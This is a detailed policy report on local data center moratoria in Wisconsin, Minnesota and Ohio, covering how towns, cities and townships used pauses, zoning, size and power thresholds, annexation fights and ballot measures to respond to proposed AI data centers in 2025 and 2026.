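Two weeks after Cloverleaf left Greenleaf, dozens of people packed a restaurant in Mishicot, in Manitowoc County, to oppose a data center there. WTAQ (2026) reported that Cloverleaf and NSI Land Services had approached local farms. One farmer reportedly received an offer of $70 million to $80 million for a project of up to 6,000 acres.

Neither the buyer behind that offer nor the size of the farm is public, so the price per acre can't be calculated. At Greenleaf's lower price of $50,000 an acre, the money would have bought 1,400 to 1,600 acres. The reported search area covers more than nine square miles, about nine times the size of the Port Washington construction site. Susan Dirkmann, a Mishicot resident, pointed out that the northern part of the town measures only about three miles by six, so a project of that size could take up half of it.

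Cloverleaf confirmed to NBC 26 that it was looking for land in Manitowoc and Kewaunee counties, but Bilyeu would not discuss specific projects or locations. It is unclear whether NSI was working for Cloverleaf or another developer.

Anthony Barta, whose family has farmed in neighboring Two Creeks for six generations, received one of the offers. He keeps close to 1,000 animals and asked whether they could stay if a data center went up next door. In NBC 26's *Lakeshore communities fight data center development with moratorium push*, Barta also argued that a single sale could change the town for everyone else. A farmer who refuses to sell could still end up beside a data center if a neighbor sells.

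### Three resolutions and what they could bind

The towns of Mishicot, Two Creeks and Two Rivers had little power to pause rezonings themselves because all three were under county zoning. On February 10, 2026, their representatives met a county planning official. Two days later the three boards held a joint meeting at the Two Creeks town hall, and each voted unanimously to ask Manitowoc County for a moratorium. Mishicot's motion specified one year with a possible six-month extension. The boards agreed to split any legal costs equally, and two of them capped their share at $3,000.

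The resolutions asked the county to halt approvals, study the effects of data centers and write standards for them. They did not bind the county, and they could not stop an owner from selling or a developer from buying. Dean Anhalt, Mishicot's chairman, told WTAQ (2026) that the towns were trying to put rules in place first, not to keep data centers out.

The Town of Mishicot's *Minutes of Special Joint Meeting of the Town Boards* (2026) show that the towns already had considerable protection against data centers. They had no land zoned for industry, the only zoning category that county staff thought might suit an AI data center. They could veto a rezoning, and a county representative could not recall the county overruling a town in 20 to 30 years. Land in the county's exclusive agriculture zone would also need approval from a state agency.

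Residents therefore asked why they needed a moratorium. Anhalt answered that the state might override local zoning and allow data centers on farmland. Standards for roads, water use, noise and emergency services would then be a second safeguard. A county pause could not prevent such a state law, and strict local rules might even encourage one, judging by the county's history. Anhalt recalled that Manitowoc County had once paused wind turbines and then tightened its rules until turbines became hard to site. The state responded with its own rules, which took the decision away from local governments.

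Nearby Calumet County decided it did not need a pause. Its zoning does not allow data centers, and a lawyer advising the county said a moratorium would be redundant, according to WTAQ's *Why Calumet County hasn’t passed a data center moratorium* (2026). That protection lasts only until officials change the zoning or how they interpret it. Menomonie signed a nondisclosure agreement in 2024, and two months later its council defined "warehousing" in the city's land-use rules to include data centers. The council reversed the definition in January 2026, after residents had found out about the project.

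### Manitowoc County's 18-month pause

The county acted within three months of the petitions. WTAQ (2026) reported that about 70 people attended a hearing of its Planning and Park Commission on March 30, and that none raised a hand when the commission asked whether anyone opposed the moratorium. All five commissioners present recommended it.

On April 28, the Manitowoc County board voted 22–1 to lengthen the pause from 12 to 18 months and 17–6 to limit it to data centers able to manage more than one petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of data (*Meeting of the County Board of Supervisors*, 2026). It then passed the amended ordinance unanimously. Supervisor Shae Sortwell, who proposed the petabyte limit, told Seehafer News, a local outlet, that residents objected to large data centers and that a blanket ban on data processing could cover even a cell phone. However, the limit doesn't match the complaints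 well, because storage capacity is a poor indicator of how much land, water or electricity a building uses.

Manitowoc County's *Ordinance Amending Zoning Map* (2026), the packet of measures for the April meeting, contains a pause on applications, permits and approvals for data centers. The county states there that the pause is not a "development moratorium", the halt on rezonings or land divisions that state law forbids counties to enact. In WTAQ's *Why Wisconsin state law can complicate data center moratoriums for county governments* (2026), a legislative analyst said that counties may adopt other kinds of moratorium. It is unclear how a court would classify this one, and the county's label may not settle the question. Using the pause to refuse a rezoning would come close to what the law prohibits. If the county applied it only to later permits, a developer could still ask for a rezoning,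 and the town's veto would be the main obstacle.

Dane County's lawyers had advised that a county pause was illegal, but they changed their advice after reading Manitowoc's wording. A county committee approved a similar measure in May. A Brown County committee declined to pursue a pause in June because every town, village and city there has its own zoning. Lin (2026), in *Brown County drops data center moratorium proposal*, reported an official's claim that Manitowoc's pause covers only three towns. The ordinance contains no such limit, and the Mishicot minutes list only Newton and Franklin as towns outside county zoning. Six days after the Brown County decision, New Denmark, a town in that county, adopted a one-year pause.

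Manitowoc's pause began on publication, so it should run until at least late October 2027 (some local reports give September) unless the county adopts new rules or lifts it earlier. In June 2026, County Executive Tyler Martell told Seehafer News that a draft of the permanent rules was nearly done and that public hearings would follow. It is unclear whether the board had adopted the rules by December.

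### Why Cloverleaf left

The resolutions cannot explain why Cloverleaf left Carlton or Greenleaf, because the three towns adopted them a month after the second withdrawal.

The chairman's refusal is the best-supported explanation for why Cloverleaf gave up on Carlton. Hardtke, the chairman, and Bilyeu disagree about how open the company was, but both say that it gave up after Hardtke opposed the project. Hardtke could not forbid a land sale, but his opposition showed Cloverleaf that it would struggle to win local support after paying for the land. *$10 Billion Data Center Proposal in Central Wisconsin Dropped* (Kertscher, 2026) reports a similar case that followed in Columbia County, where a town chair insisted on a public process for a $10 billion proposal and the company did not pursue a deal.

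Public opposition probably mattered more in Greenleaf. Cloverleaf attributed its withdrawal to local leaders, but on January 5 those leaders were still gathering information and had taken no firm position. Residents spent the following week organizing against the project, and some owners refused to sell, which could have left gaps in the site. Both explanations rely heavily on the company's own statements, and a developer may rather cite local wishes than admit to problems with the price, the power supply or the land.

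There is no clear evidence that Cloverleaf left the Mishicot area. When the county adopted its pause, Supervisor Kevin Behnke said developers had contacted landowners in the north of the county but not the county itself. Bilyeu told WTAQ (2026) that Cloverleaf would "wait and see". He welcomed moratoria that led to clear guidelines and said outright bans would concern him more. Sortwell thought the pause at least showed Cloverleaf that the county would not "just roll over".

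Cloverleaf kept looking elsewhere, expressing interest in a site on the far east side of Madison and holding talks with the village of Wrightstown, which has a separate government from the town that had turned the company away in January. Lin described the project under discussion in that area as an AI data center of nearly 1,000 MW. In May, company executives answered residents' questions at a public meeting. Hardtke said they had refused to hold such a meeting in Carlton. On August 11 the village's voters opposed municipal support for a large data center by 1,033 to 151, according to NBC 26's *Village of Wrightstown voters say no to data center development*. The vote was advisory, so the village board could still negotiate with Cloverleaf.

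## Choosing what to pause: Eagan's limits on size and distance

Eagan, a suburb south of St. Paul, controls its own zoning, and a Minnesota statute provides for pauses, so the city could impose one, which the three lakeshore towns could not do. Just before the vote, the Star Tribune reported that the city wanted a pause in place before another proposal surfaced. With no particular project to stop, the council had to decide in advance which data centers to pause, and it set one limit on electricity and another on distance from homes.

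### The vote of February 17, 2026

The council held a public hearing on Ordinance No. 643 and passed it unanimously the same evening. According to the City of Eagan, Mayor Mike Maguire said the "size and scope" of the new generation of data centers made the council hesitate. Colvin reported that Maguire also wanted to know how a larger data center in Minnesota would compare with one in Virginia or Georgia. Both states have many data centers but warmer weather, so their cooling figures may not apply in Minnesota.

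Residents at the hearing spoke about energy and water. Susan Johnson, who had watched data centers spread around the Great Lakes region, praised Eagan as the first city in Minnesota to "pull back on the reins". The Star Tribune attributed the city's interest to residents' questions about projects elsewhere in the region. More than ten potential large data centers were then in development around the state, and people in Farmington, Monticello and Hermantown were already arguing over projects there.

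The pause runs through February 17, 2027, unless the council lifts it earlier.

### Two separate tests

Accounts of the ordinance differ on what it covers. Colvin wrote that it focuses on projects using more than 20 MW within 500 feet of homes, which suggests a project must meet both conditions to be covered. MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026) repeated that description in July.

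According to the city, no new data center may be within 500 feet of homes or use more than 20 MW. FOX 9's *Minnesota's first-ever ban on data center, crypto operations approved*, which was published with the ordinance, also joins the two tests with "or", as does *Minnesota Moratoria* (2026), an inventory whose Eagan entry draws on a draft of the ordinance. The pause therefore applies to a project that meets either test, which makes it much wider than a halt on large data centers close to homes.

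| Hypothetical new center | Either test is enough (the ordinance) | Both tests required (the mistaken reading) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 MW, 400 feet from homes | Paused | Not paused |
| 30 MW, 1,000 feet from homes | Paused | Not paused |
| 30 MW, 400 feet from homes | Paused | Paused |
| 15 MW, 1,000 feet from homes | Not paused | Not paused |

The 15 MW center at 400 feet is well under the electricity limit, but the distance test alone is enough to stop it. If the developer moved it about 100 feet farther away, it could go ahead under the city's ordinary zoning.

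The distance test may also cover more land than the phrase "500 feet of homes" suggests. The draft measured from property zoned or "guided" for residential use, and "guided" means that a city's comprehensive plan designates the land for that use, whether or not anyone has built there yet. An empty field planned for housing could therefore block a data center nearby.

### Expansions, repairs and cryptocurrency mining

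If a pause covered only new buildings, owners could still enlarge existing ones. FOX 9 reported that Eagan would issue no building permits for construction, alteration or expansion during the pause, except for necessary repairs. The draft described in *Minnesota Moratoria* was a little looser, permitting improvements to existing or approved data centers if the improvements did not enable electricity use above 9 MW.

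If the final ordinance kept that provision and the 9 MW limit applies to a center's total use, a developer could build a new 19 MW center far from any homes, but the owner of an existing 5 MW center could not expand it to 10 MW. The council may have wanted to keep its existing centers small, but none of the published accounts explains the 9 MW figure.

The ordinance also applies the same two tests to cryptocurrency mining, in which computers compete to validate transactions and earn digital currency. A mining operation looks like a data center from outside and needs similar electricity and cooling, but it does not store or process data for customers in the usual way. If the ordinance had not named mining, an owner could have argued that the pause on data centers did not apply.

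### Eagan's own data centers

The city lists four data centers, all of which it had approved before the pause. Two were already open:

- The former Unisys site on Pilot Knob Road has an enterprise data center, which the new owner intends to keep running.
- DataBank's colocation center, at 90,000 square feet, opened in 2015.

The other two were under development when the council voted. Centra, a Boston company, was converting a former Thomson Reuters data center into a 100,000-square-foot colocation center that would use 12 MW. Oppidan, a Minnesota developer, was building a 61,554-square-foot center that would use 5 MW. The city expected both to open in the second half of 2026.

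Neither Centra's nor Oppidan's data center would exceed the 20 MW limit if it were proposed today, so whether the pause stopped it would depend on its distance from the nearest residential land. The city evidently meant the electricity limit for larger centers than those it already had. In *Humphrey School and Law School Experts Help Cities Navigate Data Center Decisions* (Graves, 2026), energy law professor James Coleman puts the peak demand of a typical hyperscale center at 50 to 300 MW. Eagan's limit is below that range but above the demand of the centers for which the city has published figures. Coleman's rough rule is that one megawatt is equivalent to about 1,000 people, so a 20 MW center would use about as much electricity as a city of 20,000.

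### Megawatts and square feet

Other cities measured size by area. Minneapolis paused new and expanded data centers but exempted downtown projects of less than 350,000 square feet, as MPR News' *Minneapolis data center pause heads back to City Council* (2026) reported. Unlike Eagan's limit, this one defines which projects may go ahead. It applied only downtown, so Minneapolis paused data centers of any size elsewhere in the city.

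Supporters of the exemption hoped data centers could help with falling property values and a shrinking tax base downtown, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis Downtown Council welcomes exemption for downtown in data center moratorium* (2026). Council Member Elizabeth Shaffer said one building's higher property value meant $2 million in city taxes instead of $250,000 (Daily Planet's *Minneapolis data center moratorium* (2026)).

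Mattoon, a small city in central Illinois, set a far lower threshold in September 2026. It stopped accepting applications for data centers larger than 21,780 square feet, or half an acre, inside the city and in the area up to 1.5 miles outside it where the city controls zoning. City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes this as small compared with hyperscale projects. The announcement doesn't specify whether the limit applies to floor area or land area, but the two would be about the same for a single-story building that filled its site.

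Eagan's newest centers allow a rough conversion between megawatts and square feet. Centra's will use 120 watts per square foot and Oppidan's about 81. At those densities, a building would reach Eagan's 20 MW limit at 167,000 to 246,000 square feet. A downtown Minneapolis center just under the 350,000-square-foot limit would use 28 to 42 MW, so Minneapolis would exempt a building that Eagan would pause. A center at Mattoon's threshold would use only 2 or 3 MW.

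Density varies far more than these two examples suggest, and the measures give different results across that wider range. The table adds two hypothetical buildings, a small one packed with AI hardware at four times Centra's density and a very large one lightly equipped at 40 watts per square foot.

| Building | Floor area (sq. ft.) | Power | Above Eagan's 20 MW? | Above Mattoon's 21,780 sq. ft.? | Above Minneapolis's 350,000 sq. ft.? |
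|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppidan, Eagan | 61,554 | 5 MW | No | Yes | No |
| Centra, Eagan | 100,000 | 12 MW | No | Yes | No |
| Small, dense AI center | 50,000 | 24 MW | Yes | Yes | No |
| Large, lightly equipped center | 400,000 | 16 MW | No | Yes | Yes |

A megawatt limit covers the dense AI center, which Minneapolis would exempt if it were downtown. That building could need more electricity than the other three, and its cooling equipment would have more heat to remove. Cooling equipment is a main source of noise, one of the neighbors' most common complaints, so megawatts are a fairly good guide to how noisy a data center will be.

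Eagan's electricity test does not cover the large, lightly equipped building, even though that building would take up more land and dominate its surroundings more than any of the others. Floor area is the better measure where residents mainly fear losing farmland or having an enormous wall at the end of the street. A threshold as low as Mattoon's covers everything in the table, but it also stops modest projects that few people would notice.

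Floor area is also easier to check. An official can read it off the building plans, and it changes only if the owner builds an extension. Electricity use can rise in the same building when tenants install newer computers. The city also has to decide whether its electricity limit refers to the power connection, the highest demand or normal use. A developer might split a project into two 19 MW buildings to stay below the limit.

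Neither measure deals directly with water. Coleman points out that some designs use less water and more electricity, while others do the reverse. A developer trying to stay under 20 MW therefore has some reason to choose a cooling system that uses more water. This is awkward for a city, because most cities control their water supply but not their electricity. The 20 MW limit also exposes Eagan to a legal argument that a floor-area limit would avoid. Eagan Capital, a data center owner, is suing on the ground that only the state's utilities commission may regulate electricity demand.

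Eagan's distance test makes up for some of these weaknesses by protecting the nearest residents from any new data center, whatever its size or power use. But sound carries beyond 500 feet, and a 19 MW center 510 feet from a bedroom window would pass both tests.

### What the study must cover

The council's two numbers are temporary, and the study is supposed to replace them with permanent rules. City staff must examine:

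- the long-term effects on infrastructure;
- the use of energy, water and other resources;
- noise;
- changing design standards for data centers;
- how future data centers would fit into Eagan's zoning.

The draft ordinance also mentioned wastewater, public health and compatibility with neighboring land uses. Dianne Miller, the city administrator, said the community development department would then recommend "reasonable restrictions" to the council, with help from any consultants it hired. That wording suggests regulation rather than a permanent ban.

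The rules could resemble those of neighboring Bloomington, which adopted its own more than three years before Eagan's vote. City of Bloomington's *Ordinance No. 2022-43* (2022) defined data centers as a separate use, set performance standards for them and allowed them in six zoning districts only as conditional uses.

No findings or draft rules from Eagan's study appear to have become public by early December 2026. That left about ten weeks of the pause for staff to finish their recommendations and for the council to consider and adopt them.

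The city may not get more time. State law would require it to hold a hearing between January 18 and February 2, 2027, on any extension. The council voted on a Tuesday in 2026, and the Tuesdays in that window are January 19, January 26 and February 2. The city would have to publish notice of a February 2 hearing by January 23.

Even if Eagan holds the hearing on time, it needs a legal ground to extend the pause. The ground for cities that had no comprehensive plan almost certainly doesn't apply, since the draft ordinance refers to land guided for housing. The only other ground is an unfinished review or process that the law requires. Unless Eagan can point to one, the pause will end on February 17. If new rules are not ready by then, the old zoning will apply to the next developer who files.

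### The communities that followed

At least eight other Minnesota communities adopted pauses after Eagan. Some acted before any developer had applied, while others were responding to a nearby project.

- Carver, April 6: The city adopted a one-year pause without an active proposal. *Minnesota Moratoria* records that its zoning code did not specifically regulate data centers and that land it might annex could attract them.
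- Rosemount, April 21: The council adopted a one-year pause to study the effects of the data center already under construction there, according to Govly's *City Council Meeting* (2026). The owner of that center is Meta.
- Elko New Market, May 14: The pause covers all data centers and lasts until May 13, 2027, according to City of Elko New Market's *Summary of Interim Ordinance No. 345* (2026).
- Inver Grove Heights, May: The council voted 3–2 for a one-year pause after a proposal from Fortress Investment Group (CBS News' *Inver Grove Heights officials approve 1-year moratorium on data centers*).
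- Minneapolis, May and June: A pause took effect when the council introduced it in May. Members gave final approval on June 25 by 7–5, to last until November.
- Rochester, November: The council approved a one-year pause by 5–1. One member, Shaun Palmer, had wanted three months (Sasquatch 107.7's *Rochester City Council Approves Temporary Data Center Moratorium on 5-1 Vote*).

Hoodline's *Inver Grove Heights slams brakes on data center plan* (2026) adds Waite Park, whose staff had found that the city had no data center ordinances. FOX 9's *Eagan data center moratorium* adds Wright County. Others were considering a pause. Hastings drafted one that would last until August 2027, and in July North Mankato's staff gave its council the choice of doing nothing, studying the subject without a pause, or studying it with one. CNHI's *North Mankato to discuss data center moratorium* reported that the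 city had no application or nondisclosure agreement at the time.

Few of these communities appear to have copied Eagan's thresholds. Elko New Market stopped every data center, and the City of Hastings' *Interim Moratorium Ordinance Data Centers* would do the same throughout the city. A blanket pause is easier to write because officials do not have to choose a number before studying the subject. It also avoids the dispute over who may regulate electricity.

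The drawback of Inver Grove Heights' moratorium was that it covered small projects too, including a 55,000-square-foot data center, smaller than Oppidan's in Eagan. The Inver Grove Heights council later exempted that project, according to MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights exempts data center project from city moratorium* (2026). Eagan's rule would have judged a center of that size mainly on its distance from homes.

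A local government could also stop a project without a pause. On the day Rosemount acted, the Nobles County Board voted 3–2 against a zoning change for a 640-acre, 400 MW data center near Worthington. Martucci (2026) notes in *Minnesota’s long-predicted data center boom is on shaky ground* that the developer, Geronimo Power, had identified itself early and avoided nondisclosure agreements. It had also promised at least 85 permanent jobs and $12.8 million a year in property taxes, which would have raised countywide receipts by 39%. The vote rejected only this request, whereas a pause would also have applied to any other developer who came to the county while it wrote standards.

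### Why the statewide pause failed

Local pauses spread in Minnesota partly because the state did not act. Leigh Currie of the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy told FOX 9 that Minnesota has no statewide permitting system for data centers, so cities must "take matters into their own hands". Minneapolis delayed its first vote to give state lawmakers time to act first.

On February 18, the day after Eagan's vote, opponents of hyperscale data centers rallied at the State Capitol. State Senator Jen McEwen of the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party (DFL), Minnesota's branch of the Democrats, described a plan there for a two-year halt. The Senate version, *SF 4298* (2026), would have barred the state and local governments from issuing any data center permit until one year after the utilities commission submitted a report on the industry. The report was due by July 1, 2027, with a possible extension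 to January 1, 2028.

The halt would have lasted until July 2028 or January 2029 if the commission met those dates, and longer if it missed them, because the bill tied the halt's end to the report's submission. The study would also have covered much more than Eagan's, including tribal treaty rights, protected species, the use of metals and the tax revenue the state forgoes. A city that wanted a data center could not have opted out, although local officials in Hermantown and Pine Island broadly supported the projects planned there.

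Supporters argued that local governments were poorly placed to bargain alone. Sarah Mooradian of the advocacy group CURE said that without state guidelines, communities compete to offer developers the best deal. Environmental groups argued that a two-year pause would let the state build a model for developing data centers rationally (Hoffman, 2026, *Data center proposals are moving faster than policy in Minnesota*).

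Neither bill got beyond its first committee. The Senate referred SF 4298 to its energy committee on March 9, and track.mn's *SF4298* lists no later action. The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4888* (2026) shows that the House version arrived on April 9, about a month before lawmakers adjourned, and lists only the addition of five authors after the referral.

The building trades made the most direct case against a halt. Tom Dicklich, who leads the Minnesota State Building and Construction Trades Council, wrote in March that too many trained workers were "sitting on the bench" (Construction Owners' *Labor Backs Minnesota Data Centers* (2026)). Kyle O'Neill of a Minneapolis-area electrical workers' union told Martucci that more than 400 of its members were out of work and that one large project would employ most of them. He estimated that a hyperscale data center needs as much electrical work as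 four professional sports stadiums.

Dicklich also argued that companies would build the centers somewhere, and that Minnesota had labor standards other states lacked. In MPR News' *At Minnesota Capitol, pushback from unions, industry halted new regulations* (2026), Dicklich asked legislators to give a 2025 law time to work. That law extended a sales tax break for data centers but required large ones to pay the full cost of their electricity. Mooradian replied that the law makes them consider water-saving technology but does not require them to use it.

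Business groups also opposed new limits. The Minnesota Chamber of Commerce's *Key issues* (2026) describes data centers as a sector of economic growth and says the Chamber opposes efforts to curtail it. The Chamber's clearest success was against a different bill, which would have banned nondisclosure agreements between local governments and developers. Business groups called these agreements a standard tool in early negotiations. Nine Republicans on a House committee voted the bill down after the Chamber and the Minnesota Business Partnership testified, according to *How Policy Around Data Centers and NDAs Are Moving* in Minnesota Women's Press, whose data center coverage CURE helps fund.

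In the evenly divided House, a moratorium needed Republican votes, so business opposition may have been enough to stop it. Business opposition is a weaker explanation for the Senate, where the DFL held the majority and chose which bills to hear. McEwen warned in March that the bill was "hung up by leadership" and might not get a hearing, according to a campaign message in *Take Action* (Lundahl, 2026). The most likely reason is that the issue divided the DFL's own supporters, with the building trades and the clean energy industry on one side and environmental groups on the other. A hearing would have forced the party's senators to choose between them in an election year.

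McEwen plans to reintroduce the moratorium in 2027. Eagan's pause will expire early in that year's legislative session, probably before the legislature could pass a replacement.

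## Pausing with limited powers: Ohio's townships

Ohio's townships have neither Eagan's statute nor a city's home rule, so trustees usually have to base a pause on their zoning power. Townships without zoning can't do this, and no township can use the power on land inside a neighboring city or village. On February 26, 2026, WYSU described the effect of the state's first pauses as "murky". By October, Ohio had more than 100 pauses, according to Marietta Times' *Ohio Supreme Court* (2026).

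### Hamilton Township: no permits to withhold

Hamilton Township, on the Ohio River in Lawrence County, has about 1,400 residents. One evening in December 2025, Danielle Fletcher saw heavy equipment arrive across the road from her home. The next day, residents heard about a ribbon cutting for an "AI Center of Excellence." Strata Expanse, a Texas company, had bought 40 acres for about $1.87 million and planned to build a data center on 10 to 12 of them, according to WOUB's *An incoming Lawrence County data center divides the community*.

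The Lawrence Economic Development Corporation, a nonprofit that recruits businesses to the county, had arranged the deal. It did not have to notify the public, because the contract was between two private organizations and Strata had not asked for a tax abatement. Bob Blankenship, a township trustee, said the trustees had "no input whatsoever". Blankenship also sits on the corporation's board, which had discussed the potential for data centers in the county in October.

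Fletcher pressed the trustees for meetings, information and a moratorium, but a moratorium could not have stopped the project even if the board had approved one. A township pause works by withholding zoning permits, and Hamilton issued none because it had no zoning. Southeast Ohio Magazine's *Big Tech Small Town* reports that none of the county's other 13 townships had zoning either. The nearby city of Ironton approved a moratorium, but the site is outside the city limits.

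The trustees held a special meeting on how to create zoning. Any new rules would have to exempt the data center as an existing use, so they could affect only later projects. Strata has told the development corporation that it might build more centers in the county. Bill Dingus, the corporation's executive director, saw little to object to in a project with its own power supply, recirculating cooling and no tax break. He expected it to provide 15 to 20 permanent jobs.

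Zoning is unpopular in much of rural Ohio. WOUB's *In Ohio’s rural areas, zoning is sometimes a four letter word* (2026) describes a March meeting in Scioto Township, Jackson County, where more than 200 people discussed a rumored data center. The trustees said they could pursue zoning but warned of "spiraling" regulations, such as rules on when to mow a lawn. Two townships in Adams County started the zoning process after developers proposed data centers there. Hamilton was also looking into zoning, but it is unclear whether the trustees had put a plan to voters by December 2026.

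### Muhlenberg Township and its neighbor Ashville

Muhlenberg Township, in Pickaway County south of Columbus, had zoning, so it could refuse to rezone land. Pacifico Energy, a California company, wanted the township to rezone land on London Road for a data center and a power plant fueled by gas from a pipeline that crosses the site. DCD's *Muhlenberg, Ohio, introduces year-long moratorium on new data centers* (2026) reported more than 700 signatures on a petition against the plan. An online petition, *Muhlenberg TWP and Community Against Data Center and/or Power Distribution Build*, asked the trustees to reject the project "in its current and any future form".

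The trustees chose a 12-month pause instead, until February 3, 2027. Trustee Jeff Wippel said it would give the township time to work on its zoning and see what the state did. A bill in the legislature, House Bill 646, would have set up a commission to study data centers.

The pause covered the project that residents feared, because Pacifico's site was in the township and needed a rezoning. The trustees could have refused that one request, as Nobles County did in Minnesota, but a pause held off other developers too. In December, with two months of the pause left, it was unclear whether the township had finished its new zoning or whether Pacifico would return.

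The pause had no effect on a larger dispute in the same county. The village of Ashville adopted a 180-day moratorium in December 2025 after the data center operator EdgeConneX proposed a project there. The village had rescinded the moratorium by April, according to *Ohio Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of the state's pauses. The village council then approved a development deal that included about $32 million for water and wastewater works, which the local outlet Scioto Post reported the village could not have afforded without the deal.

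Opponents petitioned for a referendum on the agreement, which covered two data centers and a gas-fired power plant. The village's fiscal officer would not forward the petition. On August 7, 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court ordered the village to send it to the county board of elections, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections*. It is unclear how the referendum ended. Township residents near the site could not have voted in it.

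### Jerome Township: pausing after the first data centers

Jerome Township, northwest of Columbus, already had two Amazon data centers when its trustees voted unanimously on September 3, 2025, to pause new data center development for nine months. Residents had complained about a persistent "industrial buzz". In WYSU's *Jerome Township puts pause on new data center development for nine months*, trustee Wezlynn Davis said the noise might comply with the rules but was still intolerable.

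Davis also thought the centers brought few jobs and too little revenue. Union County officials had approved 10-year tax abatements for both, which reduced the township's share of commercial taxes. Amazon replied that it had paid $1.1 million in property taxes in the county in 2024 and supported an average of 2,360 full-time equivalent jobs there each year. It did not say how many were permanent data center jobs.

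In *Central Ohio Township Places Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025), the Ohio Manufacturers' Association objected to what it called the "vilification of data centers". It linked the pause to the state utility regulator's recent decision to let a utility impose extra charges and commitments on data centers. It argued that the evidence on their electricity use and the strain on the grid did not justify such hostility.

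That objection applies to only part of Jerome's case. Davis did want data centers to supply their own electricity, but evidence about the grid is irrelevant to the noise, the lost taxes and the risk of fire, which also concerned Davis after an April fire reportedly occupied firefighters for more than 30 hours.

The pause affected up to four projects that were already in development. The association said the pause halted the "receipt, processing, issuance or approval" of zoning certificate applications, which seems to include applications already on file. Yet WYSU, citing the Columbus Dispatch, reported that the township approved data center permits after the pause began. The most likely explanation is that those projects had earlier approvals, which a halt on new certificates would not cancel.

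Davis wanted to use the nine months to change data centers from a permitted use to a conditional use. The pause was due to end around June 3, 2026. It is unclear whether the trustees made that change, adopted other rules or extended the pause.

### Land that a township doesn't control

In Athens County, a New York developer inquired about 300 acres that straddle Athens and Dover townships. The Athens County Independent's *Trustees OK yearlong pause on zoning for data center* reported that Athens Township's trustees halted zoning permits for up to a year after dozens of residents attended local meetings. Their vote could not bind Dover Township, so the developer might still build there if that part of the site was large enough and local rules allowed it.

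Annexation can also take land out of a pause. Jackson Township (2026), which is next to Grove City in Franklin County, pointed this out in a letter about its one-year pause to residents, many of whom were already pressing the city council to adopt similar protections. Canton Township's pause, adopted in April, did not affect land that the city of Canton had already annexed and earmarked for data centers.

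Monclova Township, near Toledo, paused data centers in February partly because it feared that the city of Maumee would annex a 200-acre site. Maumee had its own moratorium at the time, which made annexation less useful to a developer. *Ohio Moratoria* lists that moratorium as rescinded by April, after which Maumee reportedly allowed data centers as conditional uses in manufacturing districts.

Annexation does require the city's agreement. Whitetail Creek LLC, a subsidiary of the cryptocurrency and AI company Bitdeer, asked Niles, in northeastern Ohio, to annex its property. After residents objected, city officials said they would take no further action on the request, according to The Vindicator's *Niles, Weathersfield speak on data center* (2026). The company had not filed a formal petition.

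### Trenton tries to annex land for Amazon

Trenton, a city in Butler County north of Cincinnati, was more willing. In June 2026 it was trying to annex about 600 acres in Madison and St. Clair townships, where Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, hoped to put up 18 buildings. *As Trenton pursues 600-acre annexation, neighboring residents worry* (Knobel and DeLancey, 2026) explains that the city used Type 3 annexation, a procedure Ohio law provides for significant economic development projects. The city council tabled the matter in July, according to WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026), but the effort continued.

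The townships did not rule out a data center. Dippold (2026) reported in *Townships move to capture future data center tax revenue* that both took steps in August toward a tax increment financing district on the land. Such a district typically sets aside the extra property tax from new buildings to pay for local public works.

Later that month the trustees of both townships rejected Trenton's petition. Madison had 243 acres at stake and St. Clair 358. In WYSU's *Madison, St. Clair townships reject Trenton's effort to annex land*, Madison's board president, Jeff Willoughby, gave several reasons:

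- The annexation would leave an island of township land that would be hard to serve.
- The petition contained errors in its description of the parcels.
- Sections of the same road would fall under different governments, with no formal agreement on who would repair them or clear the snow.

Amazon had offered each township $5 million. Willoughby said Trenton treated the matter as purely financial, while the township first wanted protections for nearby residents. St. Clair trustee Dustin Gadd complained that Trenton had communicated too little and too late.

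The two votes required Butler County's commissioners to hold a public hearing, where Trenton could answer the objections. The county administrator understood that the city could also correct its petition. The commissioners would then make the final decision.

The hearing never took place because Trenton withdrew its petition, as *Public hearing canceled after Trenton withdraws annexation petition* (Knobel, 2026) reported on September 15. Two weeks earlier, the Ohio Supreme Court had ordered the city council to put a data center ban before voters. According to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*, the council had improperly refused to certify the proposal, although residents had collected more than twice the required signatures.

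The amendment to the city's charter would prohibit building data centers over 25 MW. WVXU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026) reported that the amendment's supporters had spent months fighting a separate 250 MW center in Trenton's industrial park. If voters approved the ban, annexation would bring Amazon's land into a city that prohibited the project. That risk probably explains the withdrawal better than the townships' votes do, since Trenton could still have won at the hearing. But the townships' objections did keep the annexation from going through before the election.

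The ban appears to have passed in November. Costello and Nissley (2026) reported in *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* that voters across the state overwhelmingly chose to restrict very large data centers.

Amazon could still apply through the townships (Halloran, 2026, *Trenton withdraws request to annex land for data center. What's next?*). Madison does not control its own zoning, so it is probably one of the six townships covered by Butler County's six-month pause. All six had asked for the pause (WYSU, 2026, *Butler County Commissioners approve short-term data center moratorium*). The commissioners adopted it on June 16, so it was due to end in mid-December unless they extended it. St. Clair was considering its own data center rules in October, the same week Amazon planned a public open house (Knobel, 2026, *Three developments to watch this week in Trenton's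 Amazon data center fight*).

### Six months or twelve

Ohio law does not specify how long a township pause lasts, so trustees have to decide. In March 2026, the trustees of Scioto Township in Pickaway County (not the one in Jackson County) argued about this at length.

Trustee Wolfe proposed a six-month moratorium. Scioto Post's *Scioto Township Enacts 12-Month Data Center Moratorium Amid Statewide Tech Surge* reported that Wolfe thought the township could finish its zoning changes in that time and extend the pause if necessary. Wolfe also asked whether a full year was legal. Other trustees doubted that six months was enough to write rules that would survive a legal challenge, and the board voted for twelve months.

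Wolfe's plan was more practical in Ohio than it would have been in Eagan, where unfinished work is not grounds for an extension under state law. A short pause also means trustees must justify any further delay in public. But a township zoning amendment takes at least about two months, so a six-month pause would leave at most about four for study and drafting the rules.

Most townships reached the same conclusion as Scioto. Of the 15 township pauses in *Ohio Moratoria*, 11 were for 12 months and none was for six months. The others were for 90 days, eight months, nine months and 18 months. Eight of the 20 city and village entries were for six months or 180 days.

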